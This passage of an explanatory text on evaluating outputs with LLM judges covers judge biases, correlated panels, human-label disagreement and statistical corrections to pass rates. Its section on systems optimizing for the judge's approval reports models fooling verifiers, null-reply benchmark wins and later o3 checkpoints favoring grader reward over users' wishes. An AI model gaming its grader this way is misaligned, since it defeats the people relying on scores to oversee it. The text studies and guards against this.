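Length is harder to correct for, because a longer output is sometimes better. In Zarei and colleagues' first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although the average difference was only 13 or 14 words. The researchers then set a limit of about a tenth of the article's length and used a program to count the words and send drafts back until they met it. After that, the longer summary won 57%. Some of the longer summaries' original wins may have been deserved, since a few extra words can hold another fact. A shared word limit makes it less necessary to work out which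 wins were deserved, but it doesn't suit tasks where choosing the right length is part of the job.

An evaluator might instead subtract points for length, but the right amount depends on the judge. Lukassen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, while all five 2026 judges penalized padding enough to reject better answers. Emotional language also affected the newer judges' verdicts. When both answers were correct but one was clearer, these judges picked the clearer one 94–98% of the time. That fell to 77–84% after the researchers added padding or an emotional tone. A language model made these changes and may have made the answers less clear, so some of the changed verdicts may have been reasonable.

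### Preference for related models

A judge may also favor text that it or a related model wrote. One possible reason is that this text is more familiar, meaning that the judge assigns it a higher probability. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned roughly twice as much probability per token to text from their own model family. Adjusting for this removed 61% of the family preference in their statistical model, though they don't claim to have shown that familiarity causes the preference.

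A judge's bias toward its own model family is difficult to measure, because a good model's answers should be rated higher anyway. Awuni and colleagues had models from four open-weight families judge their own and each other's answers, producing 9,312 judgments. In the simplest comparison, the Qwen judge favored Qwen's answers over other families' by 16 percentage points, while the Yi judge seemed almost neutral. But Qwen also wrote the best answers in the group and Yi the worst.

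The researchers compared different judges on the same answers. Counting a tie as half a win, Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time with a Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other judges. Yi's answers won 49.7% with a Yi judge and 42.1% with the others. In all four families, the corrected preference for the judge's own family was positive, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

A judge can favor its own outputs even when it grades against a rubric. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas", so they knew when an output had failed. Some judges were over 50% more likely to pass a failed criterion if the output was their own. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, after adjustment for its general leniency. The Llama 4 judges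 showed no strong preference of this kind.

Earlier studies probably overstated how much judges favor their own answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge that can't answer a question may accept a wrong answer to it no matter which model wrote it. They replaced the judge's own inferior answers with other models' inferior answers to the same questions. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39% chance of winning, only about 7 percentage points more than it gave the substitutes. With this comparison, about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance.

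Hiding the models' names may not do much to stop a judge from favoring its own output. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that it removed only about 8% of this self-preference in medical evaluations. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the preference disappeared without names, but their models made selections instead of writing text. The results probably differ because the medical answers still had a recognizable style without the names. Removing labels is still worthwhile, because Chae and colleagues also found that the label "self" raised scores and "other" lowered them, whichever model had made the selection.

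A better remedy is to use a judge from a developer with no model in the comparison. If the airline is choosing between an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model, it can use a Google model as the judge. This is harder for a leaderboard that includes every major developer. Developers also train models on the outputs of other developers' models, so a judge can be related to a candidate from a different developer.

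### Panels and shared errors

If no neutral judge is available, a leaderboard's maintainers can take a majority vote of several judges. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of models from five families was at least as accurate as its members and less prone to self-preference, although it still showed some. A panel helps less than its size suggests, because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

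A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened less than once.

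*SynthAVE* (2026) checked labels for online shopping products with a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt. Because the judges were correlated, the panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The formula behind the 2.6 estimate gives about 1.8 votes for three judges from different families, so the other 18 would add less than one. The panel was still more accurate than any single judge.

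Asking the same judge several times can help even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, took a majority of five verdicts from the small model Qwen3-1.7B, and its accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%. (Repeated votes helped more on RuVerBench, perhaps because judges' mistakes on long material vary more from run to run.)

A more elaborate approach is to pick the judges separately for each item. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, trained a program to predict from the text which of ten judges would agree with human experts, and gave those judges more weight. The resulting scores followed expert ratings more closely than those of fixed panels or single judges. But the program needs human ratings for every task and criterion it covers, and an evaluator would have to check that it still works when the outputs change.

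### Replacing the judge

Evaluators often switch to a newer judge, either because it seems better or because the old one is no longer available. Yang and colleagues conducted their July 2026 audit mainly to find out whether such upgrades reliably improve the measurement. They tested four Qwen3 models of increasing size and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 as judges on four datasets with human labels. They used two models from other developers as a reference.

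| Dataset | Items | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, deliberately difficult pairs | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM, pairs on varied topics | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena, users' votes | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict, technical support answers | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

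The largest Qwen3 model was far better than the smallest on LLMBar but no better on PandaLM. The drop on Judge's Verdict could be chance, since that dataset is small. The researchers also compared each model with the next one up, and only two of the 18 comparisons showed a clear difference after correction for multiple tests. Both were between the two smallest Qwen3 models. None of the MiniMax upgrades made a reliable difference.

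Similar accuracy doesn't make two judges interchangeable, though. Suppose an old judge and its replacement are each right on 80% of comparisons. If they never get the same comparison wrong, they disagree on 40% of them, and the new judge's mistakes may favor a different system. After upgrading the judge, the airline could see its agent's score rise even though the agent hasn't changed.

The software around the judge can also affect the score. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, pairs of judges debated each verdict, and accuracy rose by up to 31.7 points between the first round and the last. But when the program couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded the answer as "A" and didn't log how often this happened. So some of the improvement may have come from formatting problems that affected the first round more than the last. Yang and colleagues don't attribute the improvement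 to the debate.

Evaluators should record the exact judge model, prompt and parsing rules, and keep the graded outputs. When they change judges, they can run both on the same stored outputs to see how much the change affects the scores, and check a sample of the disagreements by hand. They can do this only while the old judge is still available. They may also be unable to regrade other teams' published results, because those teams seldom share every output.

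### Criteria with more than one defensible verdict

Checking a judge against human labels assumes that the labels are right, but sometimes a careful person thinks two labels are reasonable. For example, a reply to the airline's customer might say, "As our policy clearly states, refunds take five days." One reader might find that rude, another might not, and a third might say it depends on whether the customer had already read the policy.

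A single rater can consider more than one answer correct, perhaps because the instructions are vague or context is missing. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It differs from ordinary disagreement, in which raters give different answers from one another. Most rating forms make the rater choose one label, so they don't record which other answers the rater considered correct.

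Suppose raters must pick one label, and 40% choose "rude" while 60% choose "not rude". Perhaps only the 40% consider "rude" reasonable. But if everyone else thought both labels were reasonable and happened to choose "not rude", then all the raters consider "rude" reasonable. The ratings are the same in both cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the raters' full views from such data unless the form has an option for every combination of labels, such as "both are reasonable".

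An evaluator can pick the wrong judge because human raters and models may resolve unclear cases differently. If most raters choose "not rude" when in doubt and a judge chooses "rude", the judge will seem inaccurate even if it would accept the same labels as the raters. Another judge that also chooses "not rude" when in doubt will look better than it is if it misidentifies which cases are unclear.

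In a test on toxic comments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first of eight judges and Mistral Small ranked second worst when the researchers used forced choices. When they allowed for several reasonable labels, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones. The conference version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, reports a loss of up to 31% from choosing a judge in the standard way.

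The toxicity result depends on an assumption about how many raters who didn't label a comment toxic would also have accepted that label. The researchers had to estimate this share because each rater had given only one label. In an early version of the analysis, Claude Sonnet 3.5 remained the best judge when the share was 20% or less, but Mistral Small overtook it at 30%. The test therefore shows that forced labels can lead to choosing the wrong judge, but not how often this happens.

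The remedy is to let raters mark every label they consider reasonable, or to add a "both" option with clear instructions for using it. The judge should get the same options. In the researchers' simulations, collecting one rating per item with these options worked about as well for choosing a judge as collecting three without them. The new options can't fix datasets that have already been labeled, and some raters may choose "both" to avoid a hard decision. The airline still has to decide what to do with a reply that is rude on one reasonable reading.

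### When a system optimizes for the judge's approval

These errors matter more when someone uses the scores to choose or train a system. Suppose a developer generates 1,000 replies, of which 10 are good, and the judge passes all 10 along with 2% of the bad ones. About 20 of the 30 replies that pass are then bad. Training can make this worse, as when models learned to fool Huang and colleagues' math verifiers.

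In 2024, researchers won automatic benchmarks with "null models", which give the same reply to every question, so a high score can require very little quality. An evaluator can test a grader for this weakness by submitting a constant reply, just as it can run a do-nothing agent through a live test. A grader that rejects the constant reply may still reward subtler tricks.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., July 2026) suggests that training can favor satisfying the grader over doing what people want. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward. Because the researchers created this conflict artificially,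 the experiment doesn't show how often released models face such a choice or how they resolve it.

A bias can influence training even if it never changes a verdict. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. They changed irrelevant features, such as the order of the answers or an invented citation. With four kinds of change, the typical model kept its verdict but shifted its probability by more than 10 percentage points on 19–24% of prompts. A check for changed verdicts alone would miss these shifts. If a developer used the probability as a training reward, the model being trained could get a higher reward by adding the irrelevant feature.

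The best protection against a system exploiting its judge is a separate set of human judgments that nobody uses for training or selection. If the judge's scores keep rising while the human scores don't, the system is probably exploiting the judge. The human set loses its value if developers keep choosing versions by their scores on it. A second judge model can provide a cheaper warning, but it may share the first one's mistakes.

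### Verdicts about safety

Developers also use judges to count how often a model's replies are harmful. Biskupski and Kleber's *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested 37 models as judges, with five kinds of prompt, on tasks such as recognizing illegal advice, personal information and text that could damage a brand. The best combination, GPT-4o with instructions to reason step by step, reached an F1 score of 0.96 against human labels, and several open models came close. Biskupski and Kleber conclude that LLM judges are a viable alternative to people for basic quality and security assessments.

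The evidence supports the word "basic". The test had 534 short items in English, including only 34 attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and one person labeled them all. About half the items were positive, but harmful replies are usually rare in ordinary use. Suppose 1% of replies are harmful, and a judge is right about 96% of the harmful replies and 96% of the harmless ones. In 10,000 replies, it will correctly flag 96 and wrongly flag 396, so about four in five of its flags will be false alarms.

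A judge's safety training can also interfere with grading. Llama 3.3 sometimes refused to grade harmful text, and content filters stopped the researchers from fully testing OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. Specialized safety filters didn't solve this, because they followed custom criteria poorly. On average, they did worse than a general model of similar size.

The wording of the judge's prompt can change the result considerably. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used a Claude Sonnet model to grade six models' replies with 12 versions of a prompt. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rephrasing the prompt without changing its structure or framing changed a model's harmful rate by 10.8 percentage points on average. A company could therefore report a large safety improvement after only editing the judge's prompt.

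Judges are also less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of output. Tests of a model's resistance to attack often produce text that differs from the harmful examples on which developers trained or checked the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges performed close to chance on such text, even though they did well on more ordinary material. Neither adjusting the threshold for "harmful" nor averaging several judges fixed this.

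An evaluator should therefore have people label a sample of each style of output the judge will grade, and measure the judge's false positives and false negatives on each. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) did this with four open-source safety judges, reporting separately how often they missed harmful content and how often they flagged harmless content. Publishing results for several reasonable versions of the prompt also helps. Neither precaution covers a style that appears only after testing.

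Deception is even harder to judge than harm, because it depends on what the system had reason to believe. Suppose the airline's agent tells a customer that the refund has gone through, and it hasn't. The agent made an honest mistake if the payment tool had reported success, but the statement looks deceptive if the tool had returned an error. A judge needs to see the tool's replies as well as the message to tell the two cases apart.

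### The choices behind a score

Choosing a rubric's weights and deciding which features of an output should count are both value judgments. Lukassen and colleagues treat emotional tone as irrelevant, which makes sense for answers to math and science questions, but a judge grading the airline's reply to a stranded passenger should also assess tone. Whether a judge is biased therefore depends partly on what the evaluator wants it to reward.

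Cutoffs involve the same kind of choice. Suppose an evaluator asks whether each of four comments could reasonably count as toxic, and 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of raters say yes. With a cutoff of 50%, two of the comments count as toxic, and with a cutoff of 30%, three do. A moderator who wants to protect users from abuse may prefer the lower cutoff, while one who worries about removing legitimate speech may prefer the higher one.

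A headline such as "50% toxic" doesn't show this decision, and the choice of judges can be just as hard to see. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the members of their panel altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes, compared with a panel that gave each model family equal weight. Even the balanced panel isn't neutral, because someone chose which families to include.

Guerdan and colleagues argue that whoever will use the scores should decide how to resolve unclear cases, because the right answer depends on what the scores are for. That works for a moderator with a specific policy. A public leaderboard's users want different things, but its operators can at least publish the rubric, the cutoff and their reasons for choosing them, along with results under other reasonable choices.

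### Human graders have biases too

It is fairer to compare LLM judges with human graders, who are also biased and inconsistent, than with an ideal reader. Zarei and colleagues cite research in which people rated longer summaries more highly and gave identical summaries different scores. Lukassen and colleagues cite evidence that fake references and rich formatting influence people as well as models. In Awuni and colleagues' study, the researchers kept the labels of two human annotators, who agreed on only 66.5% of pairs, slightly less often than GDPval's professionals did.

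A language-model judge can be as good as another person on one task and clearly worse on another. Yang and colleagues compared judges with people on two of their datasets, using kappa to measure agreement. On the technical support answers, the best judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.62, while people's agreement with one another was 0.56. On PandaLM, the best judge reached 0.75, compared with 0.92 for people.

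A model judge's biases are also easier to study than a human reviewer's, because an evaluator can repeat thousands of comparisons in reverse order without the first round affecting the second. Biskupski and Kleber ran their 12 best models five times on the same items and found at least 95.5% agreement between runs for every combination of model and prompt. But if a company replaces twenty reviewers who have different biases with a single judge, that judge's biases affect every score.

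## Testing a judge and correcting its scores

Before the airline lets a judge grade thousands of replies, it can have people grade a few hundred of them and compare their verdicts with the judge's. The comparison can show whether the judge is good enough to use and how far its pass rate is from the one people would have reported, so the airline can correct that rate.

### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of outputs on which the judge and human graders give the same verdict. Like plain accuracy, it can be high even when the judge can't tell good outputs from bad ones. If human graders pass 90 of 100 replies, a judge that always answers "pass" scores 90%.

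Cohen's kappa, which several of the studies above report, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement two graders would reach by chance if each kept the same pass rate but gave verdicts at random. In the example, people pass 90% of replies and the judge passes 100%, so $p_e = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$, and kappa is 0. A judge that passes 84 of the 90 good replies and rejects 6 of the 10 bad ones also agrees with people 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0.49.

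Kappa still depends on the mix of outputs. A judge that passes 90% of good outputs and rejects 80% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.70 if half the outputs are good, 0.53 if 90% are, and 0.12 if 99% are, although the judge is equally skilled in all three cases. It is therefore worth also reporting the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of good outputs it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of bad outputs it rejects.

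Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 judges, using about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people 79–85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Much of this gap probably comes from ties, because the raw agreement figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie. The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it. They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about a third. At that rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the highest kappa, would have a kappa of 0.77 for its 84.9% agreement, instead of the reported 0.51.

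The judges' rankings also depended heavily on the test data. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. The airline would learn more from testing judges on a few hundred of its own replies than from either ranking.

### The same verdict and the right verdict

A judge is *reliable* if it gives the same verdict each time it grades the same output, and *valid* if the verdict is right. Reliability is much easier to measure because it doesn't require human labels, so it is tempting to report it alone.

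In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability on MT-Bench, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It also had the worst position bias. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, yet one of the two positions won about 69% of the time. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly reliable, so this combination isn't the paradox they call it. High repeatability is also to be expected because all their runs used a temperature of zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output.

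*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that, on its measures, reliability and validity place no bound on each other. If validity means accuracy, however, low reliability does limit it. When two runs of a judge disagree on 40% of pass-or-fail verdicts, one run must be wrong on each of those verdicts, so their average error rate is at least 20%. Two runs that agree perfectly can still have any error rate.

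In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested for a more basic fault, a judge's preference for one of two identical answers. They call this dark current, after the small signal that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. They gave judges 102 pairs of duplicates and 102 pairs in which one answer was better according to the benchmark's labels. Two judge models, each with a neutral and a strict prompt, never preferred one duplicate to the other.

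The second set matters because a judge that answers "tie" to everything would do equally well on the duplicates. With the neutral prompt, the two models picked the better answer 82% and 87% of the time. With the strict prompt, they did so 59% and 79% of the time, and both fell short of the researchers' standard, which required the lower end of the estimate to reach 75%. In an earlier experiment, a strict prompt stopped one of these models from inventing differences between equally good answers, but it also made the model call real differences ties.

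Averages can also hide a weakness. On a further 485 items, another judge passed both tests overall. But on the 154 pairs that tested whether a reply followed precise instructions, it picked the better answer only 58 times (38%) with the strict prompt. An evaluator who cares about exact instructions would need to check those pairs separately.

### Whether a judge can replace a person

Even with a well-measured kappa, the airline can't tell whether the judge is good enough, because people also disagree with each other. METR had the same problem with its maintainers, who accepted only 68% of patches that their projects had already merged. A fairer standard is whether the judge does about as well as another person would.

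Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this standard into a statistical test:

1. At least three people label a sample of 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels the same items.
2. The evaluator sets one person aside. For each item, a program checks how well the judge's label matches the remaining people's labels, and how well the absent person's label does.
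3. The program computes the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the person, $\rho^f$, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge, $\rho^h$. Equal matches count toward both.
4. A paired t-test checks whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge being cheaper.
5. The program repeats this for every person and adjusts for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

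Suppose that on 100 replies the judge matches the others better on 10, the absent person does on 18, and the two do equally well on the remaining 72. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.82 and $\rho^h$ is 0.90. The judge wins this comparison with an allowance of 0.2 but not with an allowance of 0.1. A judge can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

Calderon and colleagues use an allowance of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost the most. This makes economic sense, but it gives the judge the most leeway on the tasks that people considered hard enough to need an expert.

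The test was run on ten datasets with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With plain prompts, almost every model passed on four of the datasets, but none passed on a set of rated news summaries. When four labeled examples were added to the prompt, two models passed on the summaries. No model passed on MT-Bench with any kind of prompt tried.

Results also varied within a dataset. When rating images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on color features, such as the number of colors, but the models struggled with shape features, such as asymmetry. An evaluator should therefore run the test on each criterion separately.

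*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that works even if each person labels only a few items, as is common in crowdsourcing. A program repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether the three labels still agree about as well as before. To pass, a judge may by default increase disagreement by at most a tenth. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations. The count rises to 95 if each judge uses whichever of up to five prompting methods worked best, but choosing the method on the test data also gives a mediocre judge more chances to pass. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

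One dataset of small photographs had independently known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could use it to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The test means little when people hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1 on a scale like kappa's, so the researchers recommend agreement of at least 0.2. Passing also doesn't show that a judge represents everyone, because a judge that always follows the majority's view of what is rude will usually pass even if a minority holds a different one.

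### Correcting for known error rates

A judge that could replace a reviewer can still give the wrong pass rate. If the airline knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate the true pass rate from the judge's.

Let $\theta$ be the true pass rate. The judge passes good outputs at a rate equal to its sensitivity $Se$, and it wrongly passes bad outputs at a rate of $1 - Sp$, where $Sp$ is its specificity. The pass rate it reports is therefore

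$$p = \theta \cdot Se + (1-\theta)(1-Sp) = \theta\,(Se + Sp - 1) + 1 - Sp$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces the formula to 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to correct estimates of how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect.

Suppose the airline is choosing between two models. The judge passes 62% of model A's replies and 66% of model B's, so B looks better. Measured against human labels, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both models, but a specificity of 0.8 for A and only 0.6 for B. Perhaps B is from the same model family as the judge, or writes in a confident style that the judge tends to pass.

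For A, the formula gives $(0.62 + 0.8 - 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 - 1) = 0.42/0.7$, or 60%. For B, it gives $(0.66 + 0.6 - 1)/(0.9 + 0.6 - 1) = 0.26/0.5$, or 52%. A is better by eight points. The counts show where the difference comes from:

| Out of 1,000 replies | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 600 | 520 |
| Good replies that the judge passes | 540 | 468 |
| Bad replies that the judge passes | 80 | 192 |
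| Total that the judge passes | 620 | 660 |

The correction works here only because the airline measured the judge's errors separately for each model. If it had used a specificity of 0.7 for both, the formula would have given 53% for A and 60% for B, and B would still have come first. As long as sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, applying the same correction to every model can widen the gaps between their scores but cannot change their order.

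Stretching the scores is useful because an imperfect judge makes differences look smaller. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, an improvement in the true pass rate from 60% to 70% appears as a rise from 62% to 69%. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge passes good and bad outputs equally often, and no correction is possible because the denominator is zero.

In practice, the airline has to estimate both rates from human labels, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues tested the correction on the win rates of six models in Chatbot Arena, using a tenth of the votes to measure the errors of GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction reduced the average error for all six. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were wide, averaging 18 to 27 percentage points.

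### Prediction-powered inference

A second method uses the human labels more directly. In *prediction-powered inference*, the judge grades a large number of outputs and people grade a small random sample of the same kind. The evaluator takes the judge's average score and adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts in the small sample:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde s_j)$$

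Here $\tilde s$ is the judge's verdict and $s$ is the human verdict, each 0 or 1. Only the judge has graded the $N$ outputs, while both the judge and people have graded the other $n$. Suppose the judge passes 66% of 10,000 replies from model B. In a separate sample of 200, the judge passes 134 and people pass 104, so the judge's pass rate is 15 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate of model B's pass rate is $66 - 15 = 51\%$.

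A poor judge's verdicts can add more noise than information. The evaluator can therefore take a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the pass rate from the human labels alone. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that with the best weight, this average is never less precise than the human-only pass rate.

The formulas in the two papers let us compare the methods on models A and B. Suppose people label 200 random replies from each model, the judge grades a practically unlimited number, and the difference to detect is eight points.

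| Method | 95% margin on the difference between A and B |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±9.7 points |
| Error-rate correction | ±13 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | ±7.6 points |

Unless the judge is accurate enough, the error-rate correction does worse than using the human labels alone, because it uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and not to estimate each model's pass rate directly. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity has to exceed about 85% on both before the correction can beat human labels alone, and at that level it does so only for models with pass rates near 50%. None of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

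The error-rate correction can work better when the labeled sample is out of date. Suppose the airline labeled replies from an old agent that got 50% right, and the judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, passed 55%. A new agent gets 80% right, and the judge passes 76%. Subtracting the old five-point excess gives 71%, which is nine points too low, while the error-rate formula gives the correct 80%. But the formula assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new agent's replies, and the example of A and B shows how that assumption can fail. Labeling a fresh random sample of the new agent's replies avoids the problem for both methods.

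*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared two other correction methods, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning, on four datasets of short texts. On average, both came closer to the reference results than a small number of expert labels alone. Design-based supervised learning did better overall but was less consistent across datasets.

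### Putting bounds on a bad judge

With only a few dozen human labels, estimates of a judge's error rates can be far off. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that limits this error by ruling out implausible values. The method estimates how often a model fails, the share of real failures that the judge catches, and the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags.

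The bounds come from the human labels, and more labels make them tighter. If people found 20 failures and the judge had flagged 16 of them, its true catch rate probably lies between about 0.67 and 0.87 (a 75% interval). The method bounds the false-alarm rate the same way. It then searches for the combination of failure rate and judge error rates that makes all the human and judge verdicts most probable, while keeping the judge's rates inside the bounds.

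On a dataset of toxic comments and one of unsafe replies, the bounds lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best methods without them. Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately lowered it by up to about 30%. Because this error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, the first reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels and the second to having about 40% more. Both reductions were largest when there were few labels.

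This introduces some bias, because a 75% interval misses the true value about a quarter of the time and then pulls the estimate in the wrong direction. When failures are rare, an error in the false-alarm rate distorts the estimate most, because almost all the outputs are acceptable ones that the judge could wrongly flag.

### How much labeling a judge can save

All these methods still need human labels, though a judge can reduce how many. Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on that reduction for pass-or-fail grading with random samples. If the judge is right no more often than the model it is grading, no unbiased method can cut the number of human labels by more than half, however many verdicts the judge provides.

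The saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Each human label becomes worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, and under the condition above, $\rho^2$ is never more than one half. The reason is easiest to see with a strong model. If a model fails 5% of its tasks and the judge errs on 5% of its verdicts, the judge makes as many mistakes as there are failures to find.

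A judge can save few human labels even when it is more accurate than the model. For model A, the airline's judge gives the right verdict 86% of the time, compared with A's 60% pass rate, yet the formula gives a savings factor of only about 2.0. For model B the factor is about 1.4, so 200 human labels used with the judge are about as informative as 277 without it.

Dorner and colleagues found similar results on real data. On MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor stayed below two except when the strongest models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no raised the factor a little, but it still stayed below two when the model being judged was stronger than the judge.

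They also show why high agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. A judge that agrees with the truth 95% of the time can still misstate a model's score by five points in either direction, so it could reverse the order of two models almost ten points apart. When the leading models differ by a point or two, agreement would have to exceed 99% to rule out a reversal. In an extreme case, a judge uses its own answers as the key, so every question that a stronger model gets right and the judge gets wrong counts against the stronger model.

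The limit applies when grading is about as hard as doing the task. The savings can be much larger when the judge has a good reference answer, or when a company tests a small, cheap model with a much stronger judge. A laboratory testing a new model that is better than every available judge can expect to label roughly 500 outputs instead of 1,000.

### Whether to trust a single verdict

A corrected pass rate describes thousands of outputs together and doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. That is a problem if the airline wants to use the judge to decide whether to send a particular reply.

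A majority vote of several judges can still be wrong, because the judges often make the same mistakes. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) measured how often a panel's majority was wrong on five benchmarks. With 17 judges, the majority was wrong 34% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 23% of the time on MMLU.

One proposed method gives each item a risk score without using human labels. The score rises when the judges on a panel disagree, when a judge's confidence doesn't fit what the other judges' answers predict, and when verdicts shift after a change that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the order of the answers. The evaluator accepts the panel's verdict on low-risk items and sends the others to people.

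Accepting only the safer half of the items cut the panel's error rate on MMLU from 23% to 6%. On Chatbot Arena, the error rate fell from 34% to 19.5%, only slightly below the 22.2% achieved by the best of four simpler measures of uncertainty. Some of the remaining Chatbot Arena errors may reflect differences in taste, since the labels are users' votes. The score also requires the probabilities a judge assigns to each possible verdict, which Norman and colleagues report that most of the providers in their study don't provide.

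If people review only the risky items, their labels can't serve as the random sample for correcting the overall pass rate. The judge probably errs more often on those items, so the correction would be too large. The airline should set aside a separate random sample, including replies on which every judge agreed.

### What if the human labels are wrong?

All the corrections treat human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either agree or have an agreed way to settle disagreements. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* criticizes audits of judges for measuring them against fixed sets of labels that nobody has audited.

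Suppose people pass all of model A's good replies but also pass a tenth of its bad ones, perhaps because they don't look up the airline's policy. The human pass rate is then 64%, although only 60% of the replies are good. As the sample grows, every correction will move toward 64% and its margin of error will narrow.

More labels of the same quality don't help with this. The airline will often do better to have two people label each reply separately, and to have an expert with access to the booking records and the policy settle their disagreements. That won't catch mistakes that both people make, so the expert should also check a random sample of the replies they agree on. For a criterion such as politeness, where a reply can have more than one defensible label, the airline also has to decide whose judgment counts before it can measure anyone's errors.

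## Dividing one task among several graders

Testing an LLM judge and correcting its scores can take hundreds of human labels for each criterion. A program that compares a refund with a $100 cap needs far fewer. This is one reason Anthropic advises using deterministic graders where possible and LLM graders where necessary. The advice is sensible, but an evaluator who follows it too literally can get precise scores for the wrong criteria.

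### Why check with code first?

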